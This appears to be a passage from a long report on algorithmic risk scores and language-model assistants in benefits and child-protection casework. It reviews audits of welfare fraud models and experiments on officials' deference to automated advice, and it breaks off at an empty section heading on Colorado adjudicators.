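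The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what DWP's figure could mean. If staff would refuse 3% of randomly chosen requests, "three times better" means that they refuse about 9% of flagged ones and the other 91% are genuine. The 7,000 refusals would then imply about 78,000 flagged requests, about 71,000 of them from people entitled to their money. The true number could be much higher or lower, because DWP puts the value of fraud and error in advances anywhere between zero and £60 million. The harm to each honest person is modest, however, because DWP found that the median delay was one day.

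A newer model could affect claimants more seriously. Under Targeted Case Review, DWP staff check existing Universal Credit claims for fraud and mistakes. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department was testing a model that picks the claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. The reviews saved an estimated £581 million in their first three years, so much more money is at stake than in advances. Errors are also more common, and the Child Poverty Action Group's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* cites DWP's assumption that about 30% of reviews would find an incorrect claim. If a similar share of the claims the model chooses from were wrong, far fewer of its flags would fall on correct claims than in the first office. But a review demands more of people than a day's wait, and DWP expects to review millions of claims.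 *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026), the first empirical study of the scheme, is based on interviews with 22 claimants who had been through it.

UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records that an MP asked in October how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff upheld and how the rates differed between protected groups. DWP replied that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" and gave no numbers. That wording seems to leave out the advances model, which refers requests for a payment decision, and probably also leaves out a model that selects claims for an accuracy check.

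### Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Sweden

Journalists have sometimes learned more about a score than the official bodies that oversee it. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of the model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. The reporters had the trained model and its training data, which covered 12,707 past investigations, so they could create fictional recipients and see how changing one detail at a time affected the score. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise the score. Some inputs were caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance. The city had suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism.

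Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored new welfare applications using only 15 characteristics, and the developers left out gender, age and nationality. An early version still wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others, so the developers corrected it by giving some past cases more weight in training. The corrected model looked fair on the old data, but when the city tested it on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved an investigation. Amsterdam abandoned it that November and later let reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw study the project. The pilot is a good argument for testing on live cases before deployment.

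Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a score to pick parents for checks on benefits for days spent caring for a sick child. The agency would not explain the model, but Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet obtained data from the country's social-insurance inspectorate on about 6,000 people whom the agency had checked in 2017. The agency had chosen about a thousand of them at random, which made it possible to estimate how common mistakes were among all claimants. The flagged cases alone would not have been enough for this. The reporters found in 2024 that the model had disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees, including many who had made no mistake.

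Of these audits, Rotterdam's explains most clearly how a score works internally, and Sweden's better shows how a score treated real people. Either type of audit can show that a score treats people unequally, but showing that a particular person lost money because of the score requires more evidence, since an official made the decision afterwards.

### How reviewers distort the evidence about a score

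All these audits rely on officials' earlier decisions, which can differ from the truth about a claim. The first distortion comes from choosing which claims to check. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, 3% of them wrong. If an office checks 20% of the claims in the first district and 5% in the second, it will find 60 wrong claims in the first and 15 in the second. A developer who treats unchecked claims as correct will train a model that rates the first district four times riskier. The office then sends more reviewers there, and their findings seem to confirm the prediction.

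Reviewers' decisions are a second source of error. DWP counts a flagged request as a correct referral if an employee refuses it, and it trains the model on the outcomes of past requests. In the first office, the model flagged 970 correct claims and 180 wrong ones. If reviewers mistakenly refuse a tenth of the correct ones, the office will record 277 successful flags instead of 180, and the model will seem to be right 24% of the time when the true figure is 16%. Perhaps few of the people wrongly refused will appeal. Hiding the score from staff, as DWP does, stops them from refusing people because of it, but they can still make the same mistakes that officials made in the training data.

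In child protection, acting on a score changes the outcome it predicts. Many risk scores estimate the chance that the authorities will take a child into foster care within two years. An investigation can lead to removal, or to help that makes removal unnecessary. If officials investigate a family because of a high score and then place the child in care, the prediction counts as correct, even if a family in the same situation had a low score and was never investigated.

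A random control group deals with the first of these problems, and evidence from outside the agency helps with the other two. Few benefit offices have any such evidence.

### Child-protection workers with a score on the screen

American child-protection agencies receive far more reports of possible abuse and neglect than they can investigate. Workers must quickly decide which ones to pursue, and some counties give them a score from 1 to 20 based on a family's past contact with public services. The families are not applying for money, but the work resembles fraud control because officials have limited time, incomplete files and a score that ranks families by risk.

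The best evidence on how workers respond to wrong scores comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county introduced its risk-scoring tool in August 2016. A high enough score marked a report for mandatory investigation, although a worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval. The fault fed some wrong data into the model, so staff saw some scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

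Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, and 57% of those marked as mandatory by mistake, so they noticed some of the errors. Deference to the score is one possible reason they still investigated so many of the wrongly marked families, but most scores were off by only a little, and many of these families may have been worth a visit. Workers were better at catching scores that were too low. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of the cases in which the true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others.

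The Allegheny workers could override erroneous scores because they had the original call and the county's records, which contained the correct data. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A caseworker who reads only a language model's summary has nothing to check it against, so the Allegheny result is weak evidence of how that caseworker would perform.

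Race was the other big concern in Allegheny. A team at Carnegie Mellon and other universities compared workers' decisions with a policy of investigating every child with a high score. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the corrected figures. Under that policy, the county would have investigated 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points, which is good evidence that they did not simply follow the score. The gap had been 7.8 points before the county adopted the tool, so the workers prevented a large increase in inequality but barely reduced what already existed.

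Stapleton and colleagues redid their analysis within months of the first version because the county told them that their data contained errors and sent a new set. In the first version, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it, at 51.0% against 46.5%. In the second, it was less accurate, at 48.4% against 50.4%. They no longer think the data show which is better, but their finding on race still holds.

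Statistics like these cannot show what officials think when they see a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues came closer in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), which analyses word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports. Some teams, chosen at random, could see a score. They looked at it only after reading the family's history and the new report and forming an initial view.

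When a score matched their view, the teams welcomed it and moved on to the next case without questioning it. They had little use for scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described such scores as useless. The screen also showed the predicted chance of foster care at each score, but the teams never discussed it.

When a high or low score contradicted the workers' judgment, they usually looked for a reason why the software was wrong, such as that it gave too much weight to old incidents or did not account for a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped drinking. Some of these arguments were sound, because the model used past records and not the new report. Others were mistaken, as when teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this model did not use such records. Eiermann and colleagues found no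 statistically significant link between scores and decisions. A high score changed the outcome in only two cases, and both times the team became more willing to act. The tool was new and the workers knew they were being recorded, so habits may have changed since.

Officials would probably treat a language model differently. The Douglas County workers' best argument for ignoring a score was that the software had not read the report. A language model can read the report, the interview notes and the rest of the file, and it gives reasons with its answer instead of a bare number. To reject that answer, officials would have to find specific faults in what it wrote, which takes more effort. The transcripts are therefore weak evidence that officials will resist a tool that produces text.

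### Do scores improve decisions?

A score may help workers even if it rarely changes their minds. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 families in another county that used such a tool. Teams could consult a score for a randomly chosen group of these families. Workers could ignore it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score, and the overall share of reports that led to an investigation did not change.

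This result is more convincing than most because the injury data came from hospitals, so the child-protection agency's own choices could not make the tool look good. Why the tool helped is more speculative. Teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, but their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through the family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the tool did better than the score would have done alone, but they had to simulate the score-only decisions because the county could not hand decisions over to software. Racial and economic differences in harm seemed to narrow, but not by a statistically significant amount, and only 4% of the children were Black.

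*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial in Northampton County that randomised supervisors' access to a risk score for 4,752 children over 14 months. With the score, supervisors provided more services and more foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen.

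Longer studies find smaller effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, analysed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 from a large western county where, because of a technical quirk, teams could see the score in the morning but not in the afternoon. Morning teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and sent more cases down a gentler track, but most of the effect appeared in the first months and then faded. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because morning and afternoon teams handled somewhat different cases. Vaithianathan leads the centre that has developed several of these tools, including the one in the Colorado trial, though the modest result does not favour her own work. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, found that adopting risk models during investigations reduced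 confirmed maltreatment by only about 1% across 121 counties in eight states.

The trials show that a score can help experienced staff who have time to talk a case through. The effect faded in the western county, which is a reason to keep measuring after a successful pilot. The studies provide little evidence about benefits officers who work alone on large queues, and many agencies will use language models in that setting.

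### What an override rate can and cannot show

From 2014, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three groups based on a questionnaire. The group determined what help a person could get, and people in the third group were eligible for very little. Counsellors could change the result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to figures obtained by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. Poland scrapped the system in 2019 after the constitutional court ruled against its legal basis.

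The 0.58% override rate may well reflect deference. Counsellors had little time, and some worried about having to justify a change to their managers. But the rate could also be low because the software usually put people in the group the counsellor would have chosen. Counsellors who disagreed may also have adjusted the answers before the software ran, which would not count as an override.

The override rate alone is a poor measure of how well officials catch errors. Suppose a tool handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. One official finds and corrects all 50 errors. Another changes 50 results at random without reading the files. Both have an override rate of 5%. The first ends up with no errors. The second corrects two or three but spoils about 47 good results, and ends up with about 95 errors, nearly twice as many as the tool would have made alone.

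The normal override rate also depends on the task. In the office where 3% of claims are wrong, a perfect reviewer would clear 84% of the claims the model flags. Reviewers there who cleared only 10% would be penalising hundreds of people with correct claims. A manager might still take the 10% rate as a sign of cooperation and the 84% rate as a sign that staff were ignoring the tool.

The useful comparison is between how often officials depart from the tool when it is wrong and when it is right. To calculate this, an agency needs to know which outputs were wrong. Allegheny County found out through a software fault, and laboratory researchers plant errors on purpose. In ordinary work, an agency can have a second official decide a random sample of cases without seeing the tool's output.

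It also helps to write down the official's view before the tool's answer appears. The Douglas County teams did roughly this, so researchers can tell agreement from deference in the transcripts. The teams agreed with many scores but changed only two decisions because of one. The method works better for a score that officials can open at the end of a meeting than for a summary they read at the start.

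## Experiments on whether officials defer to automated advice

Since the 1990s, researchers have given people wrong advice in experiments to see whether they follow it, and the results seem to conflict. Students in a flight simulator followed a faulty computer's advice most of the time, while Dutch civil servants almost always ignored a misleading score. Differences in what the experiments compared explain part of the conflict.

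### Two designs that answer different questions

Some researchers give everyone the same advice but tell half of the participants that it came from an algorithm and the other half that it came from a human expert. This shows whether people trust a machine more than a person. Other researchers give one group a machine that is sometimes wrong and let another group work without it, which shows how much harm the wrong advice does.

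In a made-up example, 100 officials each decide a claim they ought to grant. Working alone, 10 of them refuse it. If either a human expert or a computer wrongly recommends refusal, 40 refuse. Two researchers could correctly draw different conclusions from these results. One who compares the computer with the expert finds no difference and may report that there is no automation bias. One who compares the computer with no advice finds 30 extra wrong refusals.

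Experiments that compare automated advice with an expert's advice are useful to an agency that wants to replace its medical assessors with software. An agency that gives a tool to caseworkers who used to read the file alone needs experiments that compare automated advice with no advice. Most offices now introducing language-model assistants are probably in the second position.

### The same advice from an algorithm and an expert

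*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) compared advice from an algorithm with advice from human experts in three Dutch studies. Participants acted as board members of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had. All of them read that the score was 95% accurate.

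The scores always conflicted with the written evaluations. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or mixed written evaluation, while one of the other teachers had a bad one. Dismissing the lowest scorer therefore meant following the score against the written evidence. Participants in the first two studies were members of the public, which is fairly realistic because parents and other volunteers sit on Dutch school boards. The third study used civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other bodies.

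| Study | Participants | Followed the algorithm | Followed the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public, February 2020 | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 2. Public, March 2020 | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 3. Civil servants, February 2021 | 1,345 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies could be due to chance. In the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that they found no automation bias, and their evidence is good on whether people prefer a machine's advice to an expert's.

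The studies cannot measure how much harm the misleading score did, because every participant was given one. The harm was probably small. Participants could also dismiss the remaining teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. In the first study, 11.2% of those with the algorithm did so, almost as many as followed its score. Some of the people who seem to have deferred to the score may therefore have chosen carelessly.

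The task also made it easy to resist the score. The contradictory evaluation appeared beside it in the same small table, and participants had only one case to decide. Many had little experience with such tools. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc warn that deference could become more common as officials get used to systems that usually perform well.

### Advice that matches a stereotype

The second Dutch study also tested selective adherence. For some participants, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname, El Amrani, instead of a typical Dutch one. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the teacher with the Moroccan surname and 8.6% when it counted against the teacher with the Dutch surname.

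This evidence is weak, because the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction (p = 0.042). A two-sided test gives p = 0.083. Nearly all of the difference also came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score, 12.9% of whom followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. This contrast between the two sources could also be due to chance, but the study does not support the researchers' expectation that algorithms would make the bias worse.

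Civil servants did the opposite, following the score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often (5.0%) than against the Dutch one (8.3%). The Dutch government had resigned over the childcare allowance scandal a few weeks earlier, and a third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They also consider that participants may not have wanted to look prejudiced, because a government-linked panel had invited them. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and in either case, answers from those weeks are weak evidence of what officials do when no scandal is in the news.

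An American experiment found a clearer racial pattern, though its participants were not officials. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked 554 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for paid tasks, to estimate the risk that defendants would commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. Only one group saw a risk score. When the score was higher than the estimate they would otherwise have made, it raised their estimates 25.9% more strongly for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for Black defendants than for white ones. The software did not use race, but participants could see it in each profile, so the inequality came from how they used the score.

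### Wrong advice compared with none

The classic experiment on wrong machine advice took place in a flight simulator. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published it in 1999, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes it in detail. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and gauges, and had to press the correct button when an event occurred. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers explained that the gauges and map were always right but that the monitor could be wrong. Out of 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

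Students with the monitor missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Students obeyed the monitor's wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them obeyed all six. The first result is the better measure of harm because it has a comparison group. The second has none, since students without the monitor received no instructions from it.

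Students who had the monitor still did better on average, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would approve such a tool, even though the people whose cases it gets wrong would be worse off than before.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the computer falsely announced an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions sometimes "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared. Officials'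 accounts of how carefully they check a tool are therefore weak evidence, especially if given from memory.

The differences between the simulator and a benefits office could make caseworkers either more or less likely than the students to defer. The students could check the monitor by glancing at a gauge and often didn't, whereas checking a summary against a long file takes a caseworker much more effort. But the students were also steering and had only ten seconds to react to a gauge, while a caseworker usually has longer and can go back to a case.

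### People and machines together

A third comparison is between a person who uses a tool and the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two groups' average results divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a fairly large gain, but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the shortfall was 0.27.

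The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. One team ran the same experiment on several tasks with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, an experienced caseworker is a useful check on a mediocre tool, but a new recruit using a very good tool may add little or make the results worse.

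Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI only, with 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples, so individual entries may be wrong. The 0.35 figure also rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experimenters test the AI alone.

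These averages measure accuracy, speed and quality, but not whether a decision is lawful or whether anyone can be held accountable for it. They also combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. They give reason to doubt that an official's approval makes a good tool more accurate, but they don't settle whether an official should decide.

### Deference to language models

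Experiments on deference to language models are newer, and few involve officials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with current AI tools and seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) asked people to plan events with help from a generative AI tool whose answers omitted some information. Participants rarely checked the answers, apparently because they did not realise anything was missing.

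In the same experiment, participants who often used such tools in daily life relied most on the advice. This is only a correlation, but it fits the warning that deference may grow with familiarity. Public servants are now much more familiar with these tools than the Dutch participants were in 2021. According to *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey in several countries, frontline workers use generative AI at least as much as other public employees but know less about the rules for it. Most public-sector use involves ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, which individuals have largely adopted on their own initiative. The Dutch results are therefore a doubtful guide to how officials behave in 2026. Randomised trials with SNAP and Colorado caseworkers are much closer to officials' actual work.

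### Remedies that researchers have tested

Skitka and colleagues repeated the flight task with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. All knew that the monitor could be wrong. The researchers told some students that they could check its instructions and others that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction.

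In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tested different ways of presenting a risk score. They asked 1,156 people about defendants awaiting trial and 732 about borrowers who might default. In both tasks the software was more accurate than people working alone, so they measured how much of that gap each way of presenting the score closed. The table lists their results for defendants first, then loans.

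| Remedy | Tested by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to check everything | Skitka | 3.31 of 6 wrong instructions obeyed, against 3.84 with ordinary training (not significant) |
| "Verify" on the screen | Skitka | No effect |
| A second person watching | Skitka | No effect |
| Training about both errors | Skitka | 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions obeyed, against 3.84; no effect on omission errors |
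| Explanation of the score | Green and Chen | No significant gain over the score alone |
| Confidence level shown with the advice | Vaccaro and colleagues | No significant effect across the experiments up to 2023 |
| True outcome shown after each case | Green and Chen | 1% and 33% of the gap closed, against 46% and 68% with the score alone |
| Own estimate before seeing the score | Green and Chen | 60% and 82% of the gap closed, against 46% and 68% |

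General warnings mostly failed. Training that described the errors cut obedience to wrong instructions by about a third, but the students still obeyed more than two in every six, and they missed just as many unannounced events. This suggests that the standard notice that AI can make mistakes may not help much, since it is closer to the "Verify" prompt than to training. The second person had arithmetic problems to solve as well as gauges to watch, so the experiment is weak evidence about a colleague with nothing else to do, but it may apply quite well to a busy supervisor.

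Making people accountable is a popular way to discourage undue deference to automation, but the evidence for it is mixed. When Mosier and colleagues told airline pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, the pilots did not do significantly better. Pilots who felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may make people careful, or careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

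Explanations made no significant difference in Green and Chen's experiments or in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, people gained more from generative AI when it explained its answers, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. It also concerns average performance, which a persuasive explanation can raise by leading people to accept more good advice, even if it also makes them more likely to accept bad advice. Research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) supports this concern, finding that explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task oneself. A reference to the exact page of the file is therefore probably more useful to a caseworker than a fluent paragraph of reasons.

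Showing people the true outcome made their estimates less accurate, because each outcome was either yes or no and many participants moved their estimates towards 0% or 100% after the first case. Officials would rarely get such quick feedback in practice.

Deciding first worked best and also reduced unequal treatment. Participants who saw only the score went above it, on average, for Black defendants and below it for white defendants, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 0.6 points when participants made their own estimate first. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 0.774 to 0.782 for defendants and from 0.802 to 0.813 for loans, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method also did not teach people when to trust the score. Those who rated the software as more accurate had, if anything, seen it perform worse. The experiment did not measure the time officials need to read the file and form their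 own view, which uses up much of the time that a summary is supposed to save.

### A welfare office staffed by language models

One simulation suggests that the order of assessment and advice matters much more than this. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), models a welfare office in which reviewers check an algorithm's eligibility recommendations. Reviewers either make a provisional assessment before seeing the recommendation or see the recommendation first. Over 16,070 decisions, those who saw the recommendation first corrected a smaller share of the algorithm's errors in routine cases, by between 16.7 and 43.1 percentage points. If reviewers who made their own assessment first corrected 60 of every 100 errors, the others would correct between 17 and 43.

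The simulation also varied the algorithm's accuracy on routine cases. Reviewers relied more on a more accurate algorithm in unusual cases, but only when they saw its recommendation first. This is a plausible explanation of how a good tool could lead to worse decisions for people in unusual circumstances. The reviewers' shifts in attention did not reliably improve accuracy for applicants with missing documents or gig income.

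The reviewers in all of these cases were four open-source language models, not people, and a set of equations tracked how their attention and trust changed over time. The paper presents its numbers as a guide to the direction of an effect and a source of hypotheses, not as estimates of human behaviour. The effect was far smaller in the closest human experiment here, Green and Chen's test of having people decide before they see the advice, although they measured average accuracy rather than corrected errors.

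The agreement among the four models adds less than it seems, because language models may share a tendency to be swayed by earlier claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier screening step can change a language model's verdict even when the model can inspect the evidence itself. The simulation may therefore be better evidence about software that checks other software than about officials. An agency that uses one model to check another's recommendations could easily test for this effect by running the same sample of files with the recommendation visible and hidden.

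## Randomised trials of language models with benefits caseworkers

Two research teams have run randomised trials in which professional benefits caseworkers used a language model's output. The Los Angeles participants advised claimants for charities, and the Colorado participants decided unemployment claims for the state. A chatbot's suggestions greatly improved the Los Angeles caseworkers' accuracy in some cases and greatly reduced it in others, while the Colorado tool made no measurable difference on average. Much of this contrast is probably due to how well each group did without help.

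### Advisers in Los Angeles

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from more than 30 nonprofit organisations between May and July 2025. These caseworkers help families apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not approve or refuse applications. They had about four years' experience on average.

To make the questions realistic and hard, the researchers took federal data on the mistakes that state agencies made in SNAP cases from 2017 to 2022 and had the language model GPT-4 draft multiple-choice questions on those topics. People who audit SNAP cases for two states then revised the questions and verified the answers. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A client over 60 who receives Social Security can, but a younger client without a disability cannot. Each caseworker answered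 45 questions with four or five options, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

The researchers randomly assigned 31 participants to a control group that answered alone, while the other 94 saw a simulated chatbot's suggestion beside every question. To create the suggestions, the researchers collected answers from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and picked the most helpful correct answer to each question. They also had a plausible wrong answer for 35 of the 45 questions, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy from 24 correct suggestions (53%) to all 45.

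| Suggestions shown | Caseworkers | Average accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | n/a | 49% |
| 53% to 73% correct | 26 | 63% | 57% |
| 80% to 93% correct | 17 | 87% | 73% |
| 96% to 100% correct | 51 | 98% | 76% |

The best chatbots added 27 percentage points to the caseworkers' unaided score of 49%. That unaided score was well above the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing, and the caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. They took a little under 40 seconds on a typical question with or without the chatbots' suggestions.

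These averages combine the effects of good and bad advice. To separate them, Gosciak and colleagues looked only at the 35 questions for which they had a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers answered 38% of these correctly without a suggestion, 72.9% after a correct suggestion and 18.5% after a wrong one. Because the control group had no advice, the fall from 38% to 18.5% measures the harm from wrong advice directly, which the Dutch school-board experiments could not do.

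Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. Caseworkers got 75% of these right when working alone, but only 29.7% after a wrong suggestion.

The answers to four questions depended on the client's circumstances, as in the medical travel example. These questions are probably the closest to real eligibility work, because the caseworker has to apply a rule to a particular person. Caseworkers got 33% of them right alone and 7% after a wrong suggestion. Changing a client's age or sex where it made no legal difference had no significant effect on accuracy.

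### How accurate a chatbot has to be

A chatbot helps on average if its correct suggestions do more good than its wrong ones do harm. Let *q* be the share of suggestions that are correct. The accuracy of caseworkers who see them is then:

*q* × (accuracy after a correct suggestion) + (1 − *q*) × (accuracy after a wrong suggestion)

For the 35 questions, this is 72.9*q* + 18.5(1 − *q*). The chatbot neither raises nor lowers the score when this equals the unaided score of 38%, which happens when *q* is (38 − 18.5) ÷ (72.9 − 18.5) = 19.5 ÷ 54.4, or about 36%. The same calculation works for each level of difficulty, which the researchers defined by how well the control group did.

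| Questions | Number | Alone | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy of the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |
| Easy | 4 | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium | 11 | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard | 20 | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |

A chatbot that is right 36% of the time is very inaccurate. It leaves caseworkers' accuracy unchanged here only because they knew so little about most of these questions. On easy questions, where they already did well, the chatbot has to be right about four times in five to avoid lowering their accuracy.

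The break-even point is always close to the caseworkers' own accuracy. The two would be equal if caseworkers copied every suggestion, and they copied enough of them to bring the two close. As a rough rule, then, a tool has to be about as accurate as the person using it, on the questions that person faces, to break even. The full test also fits this rule. The regression line that Gosciak and colleagues fitted to all 45 questions implies a break-even point of 48%, compared with an unaided score of 49%, although 48% is just below the lowest accuracy they tested.

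A chatbot can therefore help on average and still hurt people with simple problems. A chatbot that was right 76% of the time at every level of difficulty would raise caseworkers' accuracy from 22% to about 55% on hard questions, but lower it from 75% to about 72% on easy ones. Real chatbots are less likely to cause this drop, because questions that are easy for caseworkers also tend to be easy for the model. About a third of the questions in the trial were easy, but the researchers had a usable wrong answer for only four of them.

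That small number is also the main weakness of the 81% figure. The figure could change a good deal with other questions, and it would be about 86% among caseworkers who passed an attention check. The wrong suggestions were the most plausible ones available, so ordinary mistakes might do less harm. The calculation also counts every error equally, though a family wrongly told that it does not qualify may lose months of food aid, while one wrongly told to apply loses an afternoon. If an agency gave wrongful refusals more weight, the chatbot would need to be more accurate wherever its mistakes tend towards refusal.

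### Why better chatbots brought smaller gains

Caseworkers in all three groups were less accurate than the chatbot suggestions they saw, and those shown almost perfect suggestions scored 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised accuracy from 22% to 65%, so caseworkers still got about a third of these questions wrong with the correct answer on the screen.

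By this formula, a ten-point rise in the chatbot's accuracy raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 5.4 points. Ten more suggestions in every hundred are correct instead of wrong, and each of these raises the caseworker's chance of being right by 54.4 percentage points. Caseworkers gain less than the chatbot because they reject some correct suggestions and would have rejected some of the wrong ones.

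The trial gives strong evidence of this under-reliance, but weaker evidence of a "plateau", where gains suddenly flatten at about 80% accuracy. From the middle group to the top group, the suggestions' accuracy rose by 11 points and the caseworkers' by 3, while a steady trend would have raised the caseworkers' by about 6. That shortfall could be chance, since the middle group had only 17 people, and a straight line fits the results at least as well as separate averages for the three groups.

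Caseworkers rejected good advice and accepted bad advice largely because they could not tell the two apart. Their estimates after the test of how often the chatbot had been right had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04, where 1 is a perfect correlation). On average, they put its accuracy at 76% and said they had followed about 70% of its suggestions. How often they agreed with the chatbot did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots, or between the start and the end of the test. The best predictor of whether a caseworker would accept the next suggestion was how often they had accepted earlier ones. They seem to have started the test with a general level of trust and kept it.

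If staff cannot distinguish good suggestions from bad, guidance that warns them to be more careful will make them reject more of both. With a chatbot that is right nine times in ten, this would probably lower accuracy on hard questions. Gosciak and colleagues consider telling staff how accurate the tool is overall, and suggest that caseworkers perhaps should not use chatbots for the most consequential questions, such as eligibility. But the suggestions helped most on hard questions, so an agency that followed this advice would need to give staff another source of help.

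### Adjudicators in Colorado

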